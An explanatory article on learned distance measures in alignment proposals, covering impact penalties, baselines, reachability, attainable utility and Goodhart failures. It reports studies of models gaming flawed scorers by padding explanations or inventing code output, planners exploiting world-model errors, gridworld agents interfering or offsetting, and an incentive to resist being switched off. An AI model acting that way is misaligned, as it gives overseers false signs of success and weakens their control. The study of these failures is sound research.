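# Learned distance measures in AI alignment proposals, and how they fail

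## What is a learned distance measure, and which alignment proposals use one?

A distance measure is a rule that gives a number for how far apart two things are, such as two towns, two photographs, two sentences, two ways of doing a job or two states of the world. A learned distance measure comes from a trained model instead of a hand-written formula. The designers feed both things to the model and compute the number from what it produces. Face recognition and document search both work this way.

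Such measures also appear in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Many alignment proposals require a system to stay close to something. In one, the system must leave the world roughly as it would have been anyway. In another, it must act much as a trusted system would. In a third, it may count something as a sandwich only if it closely resembles sandwiches that people have approved. Each requirement needs a measure of closeness. When nobody can write down the right measure, designers learn one from data or take one from a model they trained for another purpose.

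### Why designers reach for nearness

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room. The most effective route may involve knocking over a vase of water. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every disruption in advance. A goal that covers only the box gives everything else zero weight. A single general penalty on change covers the vase, the socket and whatever the designer forgot.

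Penalizing large changes makes sense if the world already suits people fairly well. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because side effects disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats the penalty as a rough approximation to the part of the goal that the designer left out. Similar reasoning supports staying near a trusted system, which has a track record, or near approved examples, which someone has looked at, whereas an instruction to "do what is good" provides no such starting point.

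Still, "change little" is a less neutral instruction than it looks, because its effect depends on how the designers measure change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which counts as either a constant feature of the room or a source of endless change, depending on how the designers represent the room and compute distance. Lindner and colleagues argue that the measures proposed so far still need some notion of which changes are valuable, which the designers had hoped to avoid stating. The approach could still work, since a rough notion of what matters may be far easier to supply than a complete one.

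### Metrics, quasimetrics, divergences and similarity scores

In mathematics, a distance measure is called a *metric* only if it meets four conditions. It is never negative, it is zero only between identical things, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than the distance from A to C. The straight-line distance between two towns is a metric.

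A *quasimetric* is a distance measure in which the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. Walking time between mountain villages is an example, because the climb takes longer than the descent. *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) cites wind and gravity as forces that make one direction harder than the other. This asymmetry matters for safety because many harms are easier to cause than to undo. A robot can knock over a vase in one movement but has no movement that restores it, and a symmetric measure would assign the same distance to both changes.

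A *divergence* compares two probability distributions. The most important one here is the KL divergence, which is the log of the ratio between the first distribution's probability for an outcome and the second's, averaged over outcomes drawn from the first. Suppose Anna orders tea every day, while Ben orders tea on half of his days and coffee on the rest. Tea has probability 1 for Anna and 1/2 for Ben, so the divergence from Anna to Ben is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence from Ben to Anna is infinite, because Ben sometimes orders coffee and Anna never does. The KL divergence can also violate the triangle inequality, so it is neither a metric nor a quasimetric.

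Unlike a distance measure, a *similarity score* is high when things are alike. One example is the share of ingredients that two recipes have in common. For vectors (ordered lists of numbers), engineers mostly use cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the score from 1 turns it into a distance measure.

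### How a distance is learned

The central component is an *encoder*, a trained network that turns an observation into a short vector. *Contrastive Representation Learning* (2020), a review of the main training method, distinguishes the encoder, which produces a general description of the input, from a second component that converts this description into a form suited to measuring distances. Training moves the vectors of some pairs of observations closer together and those of other pairs further apart.

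Face recognition gives a clear worked case, though an old one. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google that turns a cropped photograph of a face into 128 numbers, scaled so that the vector has length one. They trained it on triplets: an anchor photograph, a second photograph of the same person and a photograph of somebody else. Writing f(x) for the vector of photograph x, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

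‖f(anchor) − f(same person)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(anchor) − f(other person)‖²

The 0.2 is a safety margin. When a triplet breaks the inequality, training adjusts the network so as to shrink the left side and enlarge the right. A triplet that already satisfies it contributes nothing, so Schroff and colleagues had to seek out hard ones. They used between 100 and 200 million pictures of about 8 million people. The squared distance between two faces then runs from 0 to 4, and in a sample of photographs with varied lighting and pose a cut-off of 1.1 separated same-person pairs from different-person pairs without error. (Squared distances break the triangle inequality, so even this textbook example is not strictly a metric.)

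The labels determined which pictures of faces belonged together, and training found features that would reproduce those labels, so no designer had to specify what makes two faces alike. With text, someone first has to decide what counts as a matching pair. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) lists the usual choices, including a question with its answer, a paper's title with its abstract, and a paper with another that it cites. A model trained on questions paired with their answers will place them close together even though they differ in meaning, and people will still describe the distance as difference in meaning.

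The choice of matching pairs affects how well the trained network performs. González-Márquez and colleagues trained the same network on the same 24,347 scientific abstracts in two ways and tested it on a benchmark of 19 tasks, such as grouping and retrieving texts. The average score was 38.9% before this training. It rose to 51.8% when each matching pair was two excerpts from a single abstract, and to 46.9% when each pair was one excerpt passed through the network twice, with different random parts of the network switched off each time.

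Distances between states of an environment can be learned from recordings of behaviour. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, aim to learn the smallest number of actions an agent needs to get from one state to another. If a recording shows the agent going from state A to state B in twelve steps, then B is at most twelve steps from A, though a shorter route may exist. In its ideal form, training makes all distances as large as possible while keeping states one action apart within distance 1 and satisfying the triangle inequality. Steccanella and colleagues prove that the true minimum action distance is the largest function that meets these constraints. As with labelled data, training pulls some states together and pushes others apart, but here recordings replace the labels.

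Earlier methods for this task mostly used symmetric distances between vectors, which cannot represent irreversible change. Steccanella and colleagues use a quasimetric instead. But under their definition, when outcomes depend on chance, a state counts as three steps away if some way of acting has any chance of reaching it in three steps. This matters for safety because the repaired state is equally near whether a three-step repair always works or works once in a million attempts.

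### Distances that nobody trained as distances

In other cases, designers take a distance from a model that was trained for another purpose. For instance, they can compare the internal vectors of an ordinary language model by their cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) divides nineteen encoders into ten that were trained for comparison by cosine and nine that were not, including BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The score of 38.9% that González-Márquez and colleagues started from belongs to a network of the second kind, which had been trained to predict missing words. Distances between its vectors were a poor guide to which texts belonged together.

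A model's probabilities can also define a distance measure. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so the KL divergence between two models' probabilities on the same prompt measures how differently the models behave, although both learned only to produce text.

The remaining source is value estimates from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Many methods also train an estimate of a state's *value*, the total reward still to come from that state. Suppose that the reward is −1 for every step until the system reaches a goal, that actions have certain outcomes, and that late steps count as much as early ones. The best possible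 value from seven steps away is then −7. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) restates the general result that, under these conditions, the length of the shortest path to the goal is the best possible value with its sign reversed.

*Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) explains why the triangle inequality also holds. The best plan from A to C must be at least as good as the best plan from A to C that passes through B, because any plan through B is also a plan from A to C. So the negative of the best possible value is a quasimetric. The theorem is about the best possible value, but a trained network only estimates that value, and its estimates may violate the inequality unless the designers build it into the network.

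### What the distance lies between

*Optimisation* is the search for whatever scores best by some rule. A *planner* is a program that searches for the best-scoring course of action, using predictions of where each would lead. The distance measure in an alignment proposal restrains this kind of search, in a way that depends largely on what it measures the distance between.

Impact measures use a distance between world states as a penalty. The system loses reward in proportion to how far the actual state has moved from a *baseline*, the state or course of events from which the measure counts change. Amodei and colleagues point out that if the baseline is the starting state, the system would resist changes that other people make, and even the natural course of events. A better baseline is the world as it would be if the system had stayed passive. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that designers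 could learn the distance across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Attainable utility preservation, an impact measure from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, measures distance indirectly, using value estimates. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, the method compares how well the system could pursue a range of other goals from the actual state and from the baseline state, and uses the average difference as the distance between the two. Two worlds that look quite different can therefore be close together if the system can achieve the same things in both.

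Other proposals measure distance between behaviours. Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often keep it close to a *reference policy*, a behaviour they trust, which is usually that of an earlier version of the same model. They typically measure the distance as a KL divergence, and either penalise it or set a fixed limit on it. Amodei and colleagues mention a related idea, in which designers start with a policy they know to be safe but mediocre and try to improve it.

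A filter can also use a distance between behaviours to replace a proposed action outside the acceptable set with the closest action inside it, which mathematicians call a projection. If a car's controller requests 90 km/h on a road where the maximum is 70, the filter returns 70, and the meaning of "closest" is clear. But if the proposal is a paragraph of medical advice, which acceptable paragraph is closest depends entirely on the distance measure.

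For concepts, the distance is measured between a new item and the approved examples, and a threshold on that distance decides whether the item belongs. A *conservative concept* is a simple concept that covers the approved examples and as little else as possible. A planner that has to make a sandwich is then allowed to make only things that fall inside the concept. Face verification also applies a threshold to a distance, and Schroff and colleagues define two rates for judging that threshold: the share of same-person pairs it accepts, and the share of different-person pairs it accepts by mistake. Loosening the threshold can never lower either rate. The designer of a conservative concept will want the second rate close to zero, even if that means rejecting many good sandwiches.

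Unlike a face verification system, which mostly receives photographs that people took for ordinary reasons, a planner chooses what to test against the threshold. If the learned distance wrongly places something easy to make close to the approved examples, the planner's search will favor it, however well the distance did on ordinary test cases.

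## How can a distance measure pass its tests and still be wrong?

People test a learned distance on collected pairs, such as pairs of photographs or of states from a robot's recordings. The measure passes if it gives most similar pairs a small distance and most different pairs a large one. In use, however, a planner's search determines which pairs are measured. The test estimates how often the measure is wrong on ordinary pairs, but safety depends on whether it is wrong on the one pair the search ends with.

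The *intended distance* is the distance the designers would endorse if they could state it. A *misvalidated distance* is a learned distance that passed its tests but differs from the intended distance in cases that matter when it is used.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with scores instead of distances. They wrote access-control rules that allow or block a request based on ten features. Only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can compute exactly which features determined each decision. They then trained small language models to explain the decisions, and rewarded them using deliberately flawed scoring programs. One of these programs checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, and the models learned to pad their explanations. One explanation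 from late in training cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

In a further test on real access policies, the overall score did not expose the fault. The padding model scored highest of all the versions that Arunkumar and colleagues compared (by a margin within the noise), although the share of its cited features that really mattered tied for the lowest.

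### The main errors

A household robot that makes tea might be penalized for changing the kitchen. An encoder turns pictures taken before and after into vectors, and the penalty is based on the distance between them.

If the gas tap was off in every training picture, training did not push the encoder to represent the tap. The distance between a kitchen with the gas on and one with the gas off may then be zero, and test pictures from the same collection will not reveal this. A heavier penalty does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero. A planner has no incentive to spend effort on a feature that the encoder drops. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that Wang and Huang proved a general version of this, in which an agent that optimises a score with finitely many dimensions must under-invest in the qualities that the score omits.

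An encoder can also represent every feature but weight them wrongly. Drawing a curtain changes much of the image, while a scorch mark on the worktop changes little of it, so the distance might be 5 for the curtain and 0.5 for the scorch mark. A bigger scorch mark still gets a larger distance than a smaller one, so tests that vary one feature at a time will find nothing wrong. But the robot will scorch the worktop to avoid moving the curtain.

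In that example, the scale error also puts two changes in the wrong order, with the harmful one nearer than the harmless one. Doubling every distance keeps the order the same, and the designers can compensate by halving the weight of the penalty. Arunkumar and colleagues found that order mattered more than level. They calculated how often each flawed score rated the worse of two explanations higher. This happened 21% of the time for the score that led to padding, and 50% of the time, the same as chance, for a score that checked only whether the model had stated the right decision. Another scoring program used an outdated rulebook with one rule missing. It often gave the wrong level but mostly the right order, and the models trained on it reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for two models trained on the exact score.

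Symmetry causes a different error. Suppose it takes one movement to spill the milk and 99 to clean it up. A symmetric measure fitted to both directions by least squares will give 50 for each, which understates the cleaning by about half. Testers can easily overlook this because they usually ask people how different two pictures look, and the order of the pictures doesn't matter to that question.

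A distance may also saturate, so that everything beyond some point counts as equally far away. Penalties on impact can fail this way. If the measure reaches its maximum once the robot has moved one chair, wrecking the rest of the kitchen adds nothing to the penalty. Scores saturate too. With the program that checked only the stated decision, nearly every answer soon got full marks, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

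### One bad pair in a thousand

Suppose a measure is badly wrong on 1 pair in 1,000, such as by assigning a very small distance between a ruined kitchen and an intact one. A tester who draws 1,000 pairs at random has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing the fault. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 pairs. Even a tester who draws the bad pair may record an accuracy of 99.9% and pass the measure.

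A planner then compares 10,000 candidate plans. If the plans cover the same mix of situations as the test pairs, the measure will be badly wrong about roughly ten of them. The chance that it is badly wrong about none is about 1 in 22,000.

Whether the planner picks one of the ten faulty plans depends on how they score. Suppose the planner maximises task reward minus distance. A fast, destructive plan has a reward of 10 and normally a distance of 50. The best careful plan has a reward of 8 and a distance of 1, so it scores 7. If one of the ten faulty plans is fast and destructive, its measured distance is almost zero, so it scores nearly 10 and wins. If all ten are slow plans with a reward of 3, the careful plan wins and the fault does no harm. If the fault were unrelated to the total score, the winning plan would be faulty only 1 time in 1,000.

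The calculation assumes that the plans being considered are distributed like the test pairs. A robot that considers only small variations on its ordinary behaviour might meet fewer bad cases than the calculation predicts. But most search methods look more closely at plans similar to those that score well, and these can include plans that the measure scores wrongly. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this effect as the search concentrating on model errors that are rare in the training data.

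*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this using published *world models*, trained networks that predict how the encoder's vector will change as an agent acts. The paper's main planner tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcome lies closest to a picture of the goal, and draws 300 new sequences similar to those. It runs 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 candidates, about as many as in the example above. In a task where a simulated agent has to pass through a door in a wall, the predicted distance to the goal kept falling as the search went on. But the share of problems the plan solved when run in the simulator peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round had solved.

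Tian and colleagues traced this to a scale error. In the training pictures the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position, yet its error on the validation data looked normal. The planner then chose plans with oversized actions. When the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 5%. The fault lay in the predicted outcome. The comparison of vectors may have been sound, but the planner minimises a number that depends on both.

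As the search continued, it relied more on the model's mistakes. After 10 rounds, the true difference between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference, and after 20 rounds it was only 44%. The predicted distance barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier one that had worked, the failing plan had the lower predicted distance.

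Training can shift the cases in the same way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums of decimal numbers with a scoring program that made planned mistakes. In one version, the program accepted wrong answers close enough to the right one, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. In another, it accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model began writing code and inventing its output, and its true score fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can follow even if the rate of false acceptances is very low at the start of training, and a test before training measures only that starting rate.

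### Silent and loud failure

A *silent failure* occurs when the distance stays within its accepted range even though the thing it should protect is lost. In a *loud failure*, the distance triggers false alarms or stops the system from acting, so people notice.

A distance that is too small tends to cause errors that nobody notices. The tea robot leaves the gas on, and the record of its penalties looks normal. Errors from a distance that is too large are usually noticed, because the robot refuses to open a cupboard and its owner complains the same day. The designers may respond by lowering the weight of the penalty or raising the threshold, which also lets through some harmful changes that the old setting would have stopped. Nobody complains about the gas tap, so nothing prompts the designers to make the penalty stricter again. If this goes on for long enough, most of the remaining errors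 will be ones that nobody notices.

Experiments support the first part of this argument, that generous errors do more harm than strict ones. The experiments used scores, and a score that is too high corresponds to a distance that is too small. In their main experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues found that scores that overrated the explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as scores that underrated them, when the same amount of wrong ordering reached the training. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction held up but the size is uncertain. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false acceptances left the model stuck at a mediocre level or made it collapse, while the false rejections they tested mostly slowed it down. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which random false rejections did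 more damage than random false acceptances.

These experiments did not test the second part, that people will then loosen the measure, because none included anyone who could adjust the score. Loosening seems plausible for a commercial product whose users see every refusal. It is less plausible where a false acceptance is expensive and easy to trace. A bank that verifies faces, for example, hears about fraud as well as about annoyed customers. Harm can also be obvious, like a broken vase in the hall, which people would notice whatever distance the measure assigned to it.

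If the designers retrain the measure on the particular cupboard that caused the false alarm, they don't have to loosen it for everything else. Sometimes nobody complains about an overly strict measure, because the system can easily avoid what it wrongly penalizes. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the scoring program rejected correct answers that used a common way of formatting equations. The model stopped using that format and ended up performing about as well as it would have with a perfect scoring program.

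The effects of overestimating and underestimating distance are reversed if the rule is to stay *away* from something. For example, if a filter rejects programs close to known malware, a distance that is too large silently lets new malware through, while one that is too small blocks ordinary programs, which users notice.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as optimisation causing the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and the *proxy* that stands in for it. For dist
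ance measures, the goal is closeness under the intended distance, and the proxy is closeness under the learned one. They distinguish four forms of the effect.

In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Choosing the plan that looks closest also selects for noise in its favour, so the plan is probably further away than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* adds that the problem remains even if the proxy is locally an unbiased estimate, because optimisation selects for places where the estimate is too favourable. This form is comparatively easy to correct, though. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule, which lets a designer who knows how noisy the measure is discount extreme readings.

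The extremal form arises when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship. Sometimes the designers learned a simplified relationship that holds only near their data, as with the gas tap. In other cases the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's range, which resembles a saturated distance. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp.

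Causal failures happen when an action changes the measure without affecting the goal. Informative answers from a language model tend to be long, so longer answers may be better on average. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, the tea robot could hide broken cups in a cupboard, which restores the picture of the kitchen but leaves the cups broken.

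The adversarial form involves another agent with different aims. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack on a planner whose goal is given as a picture. Changes to the picture too small for people to see closed between 82% and 97% of the squared distance between its vector and that of a different goal.

Knowing these ways a proxy can fail is not enough to predict whether it will. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens to a goal as selection gets stricter on a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving. When the goal has variance 4 and an independent error has variance 1, a plan that scores 10 units above average on the proxy is on average 8 units better than average on the goal, because 4/5 of the proxy's variance comes from the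 goal. Yet among the top-scoring plans, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. A lack of correlation among the top-scoring plans therefore doesn't show that optimisation has become harmful. It can be harmful when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large errors are relatively common.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse a simple search, which generates n candidates independently and takes the one with the highest score. Their subject is right and wrong answers from a language model, but the mathematics applies equally to harmless and harmful plans that a planner scores by closeness. Suppose that both groups of scores follow bell curves, with means μ₁ for harmless and μ₂ for harmful plans, and standard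 deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If the harmless plans look closer on average but the scores of the harmful plans vary more, a small search tends to help and a large one to hurt. The best-looking harmful plan catches up with the best-looking harmless plan at roughly

n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the harmless plans have a standard deviation of 1. If the harmful plans have a standard deviation of 1.25, the harmless plan looks closer in 73% of one-to-one comparisons, and the turning point is about 3,000 candidates. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the harmless plan still looks closer in 71% of comparisons, but the turning point is about 7 candidates. (The formula is rough, especially for small numbers.) A test of one-to-one comparisons would barely distinguish these two measures, although one can support a search hundreds of times larger than the other.

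### When an imperfect distance does no harm

The same theory also shows why an imperfect distance can be good enough, because the system may never search far enough to reach the turning point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information designers can supply, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough.

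Tian and colleagues found many harmless cases. They tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems that the search had solved along the way, and in two of those six it failed on none. Even the task with the wall caused little trouble under its standard rules, which stop each search after 10 rounds and let the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. The agent had solved 88% of the problems by its second plan.

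*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward can start to fall. The rule worked in every test, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Designers also need to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be in order to decide when to stop.

Errors are also less harmful when they are unrelated to what the system does. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained language models to write short programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. If this happens with probability p, the average learning signal is 1 − 2p times the correct one, at least before the training method limits the size of its updates. At p = 20%, the signal has 60% of its full strength and still has the correct direction.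 Average performance at that rate was within one percentage point of training without errors, with an interval from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a problem came up, and they state that their controlled experiments do not cover persistent blind spots. A trained encoder normally gives the same wrong distance every time it processes the same pair, so a planner that has found a useful error can keep using it. The errors are harmless only if they stay unrelated to task reward on the plans the search actually reaches. That can change when someone improves the planner but not the distance. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search on the wall task from 30 rounds to 60, success fell from 39% to 28%.

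## How do impact measures penalise distance between world states?

An impact measure needs more than a distance. Its designers also have to choose which state to compare the actual world with, and how much reward each unit of distance should cost. Lindner and colleagues write the general form roughly as

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

In this formula, s_t is the state of the world at time step t, and R_spec is the reward the designers specified for the task. The baseline b_t is the state that counts as "no impact" at that step. The *deviation measure* d gives the distance between s_t and b_t, and the non-negative weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

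Unlike a ban, a penalty lets an agent make a harmful change when the reward is large enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that breaks a vase in a hurry with a robot cook that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible changes would forbid both. Suppose instead that each breakage has a distance of 1 and λ is 5, so the penalty for each is 5. If the route that breaks the vase saves time worth 1 and the omelette is worth 20, the first robot walks around the vase and the second still breaks the eggs.

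### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which, as Amodei and colleagues warned, gives the system a reason to resist changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to reach a certain square. But once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and it is penalised for that loss. With two of the deviation measures described below, the agent took the sushi off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

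The *inaction* baseline is the world that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a similar baseline, the world in which nobody succeeded in turning the AI on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI's failure to turn on has a definite probability.

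This baseline causes a different problem called *offsetting*. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the inaction world the vase breaks, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. If the penalty is 2 points per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 30 points by keeping the vase intact. It scores higher if it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues observed this behaviour with several deviation measures.

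*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at its latest step, with all its earlier actions unchanged. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent is penalised only once and has nothing to offset.

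Comparing only the latest step can miss delayed harm. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole when the states are compared, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers therefore simulate what would follow from the agent's action and from doing nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the outcomes. These simulations are called *inaction rollouts*.

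Turner and colleagues tested the choices in five gridworlds, simulations on a small grid of cells. Their full method, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, got the best possible result in all five. With the starting-state baseline, the agent blocked a moving pallet unrelated to its task. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescued a vase and then let it break. The researchers built or chose these worlds to expose faults they already had in mind, and Krakovna and colleagues describe avoiding such faults as a bare minimum.

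The stepwise baseline also has faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that rollouts in which the agent stays idle misjudge any action that needs a follow-up, such as a jump, because the simulated agent can't prepare to land.

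In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Krakovna said she no longer favoured the stepwise baseline. Her example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it then does nothing, the door stays open, and the wind may knock things over inside. Closing the door would undo the agent's own side effect, but the stepwise baseline counts it as a new deviation. She now prefers the ordinary inaction baseline, and would prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase remains intact.

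Lindner and colleagues doubt that rewarding the end state is enough to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to stop offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harms, and many tasks have no clear end state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished the task also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field still needs a baseline that permits closing the door but not breaking the vase.

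### How far apart are two states?

Suppose a robot in a room of 5 by 5 cells can push a crate but not pull it. To move the crate, the robot has to stand on the side opposite to where the crate should go. While the crate is away from the walls, the robot can bring it to any of the 25 cells. Once the crate touches a wall, the robot can't get behind it and can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 5 cells. If the crate reaches a corner, the robot can't move it again.

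Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world by millions or even billions of variables that have as little as possible to do with each other. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. It doesn't matter whether anyone cares about Io. The hope is that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. In the simplest version, the distance is a weighted sum of the changes,

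d = w₁|v₁ − v₁′| + w₂|v₂ − v₂′| + …

where vᵢ is the actual value of a variable, vᵢ′ is its baseline value and wᵢ is its weight.

Armstrong and Levinstein's formula compares the probability of every possible combination of the variables' values with the AI on and with the AI off, and the penalty is the largest difference. With billions of variables, this penalty can be far too small. Suppose each of the two futures is spread evenly over a million combinations, and they have none in common. The futures are then completely different, but the largest difference in probability is only one in a million. Adding up all the differences and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula could work.

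Plain state change is the weighted sum with equal weights. If the variables record which cells hold the crate, every push changes two variables, one for the cell the crate leaves and one for the cell it enters. A push across the middle of the room therefore produces the same distance as a push along the wall into the corner. Designers could give the corner cells a higher weight, but they would need to know beforehand that corners matter.

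A distance based on what remains possible needs no such foresight. The simplest one is *unreachability*. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. If time doesn't matter, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from x to y. The distance is then

d = 1 − R(s_t; b_t)

If the robot pushes a crate in the interior, it can walk around the crate and push it back, so the original push has a distance of 0. A push into the corner has a distance of 1. If each move needed to return the crate multiplies reachability by 0.99, the interior push has a distance of about 0.05, because the robot needs four moves to get behind the crate and a fifth to push it back.

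But pushing the crate from the interior to a wall also gives a distance of 1. If the baseline is the starting state, with the crate in the middle of the room, the penalty reaches its maximum when the crate touches the wall, so pushing it on into the corner does not increase the penalty. In a similar gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this penalty took the shortest path and left the box stuck in a corner, regardless of the baseline.

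Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which considers every state instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max( R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 )

The sum runs over all states s, and |S| is the number of states. The distance is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero. If only the position of the crate matters, there are 25 states. The interior push makes no state unreachable, so its distance is 0. The push into the corner cuts off 4 of the 5 positions the crate could still reach, so its distance is 4/25, or 0.16.

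*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, each standing for a goal the system might have had. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the system could expect to collect under the i-th function if it takes action a in state s and then pursues only that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definition is

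PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty is a distance in a space with one axis for each auxiliary goal.

To apply AUP to the crate, suppose each auxiliary goal gives every crate position a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot has unlimited time to bring the crate to the best position available. With n positions available, the best reward is n/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.96 for 25 positions, 0.83 for 5 and 0.50 for 1. The table shows the average change for one goal, before scaling. In every row, the baseline is the state just before the push, and time doesn't matter.

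| | Within the interior | From the interior to a wall | Along a wall into the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions open to the crate | 25, then 25 | 25, then 5 | 5, then 1 |
| Cells changed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unreachability | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Attainable utility, random goals | 0 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

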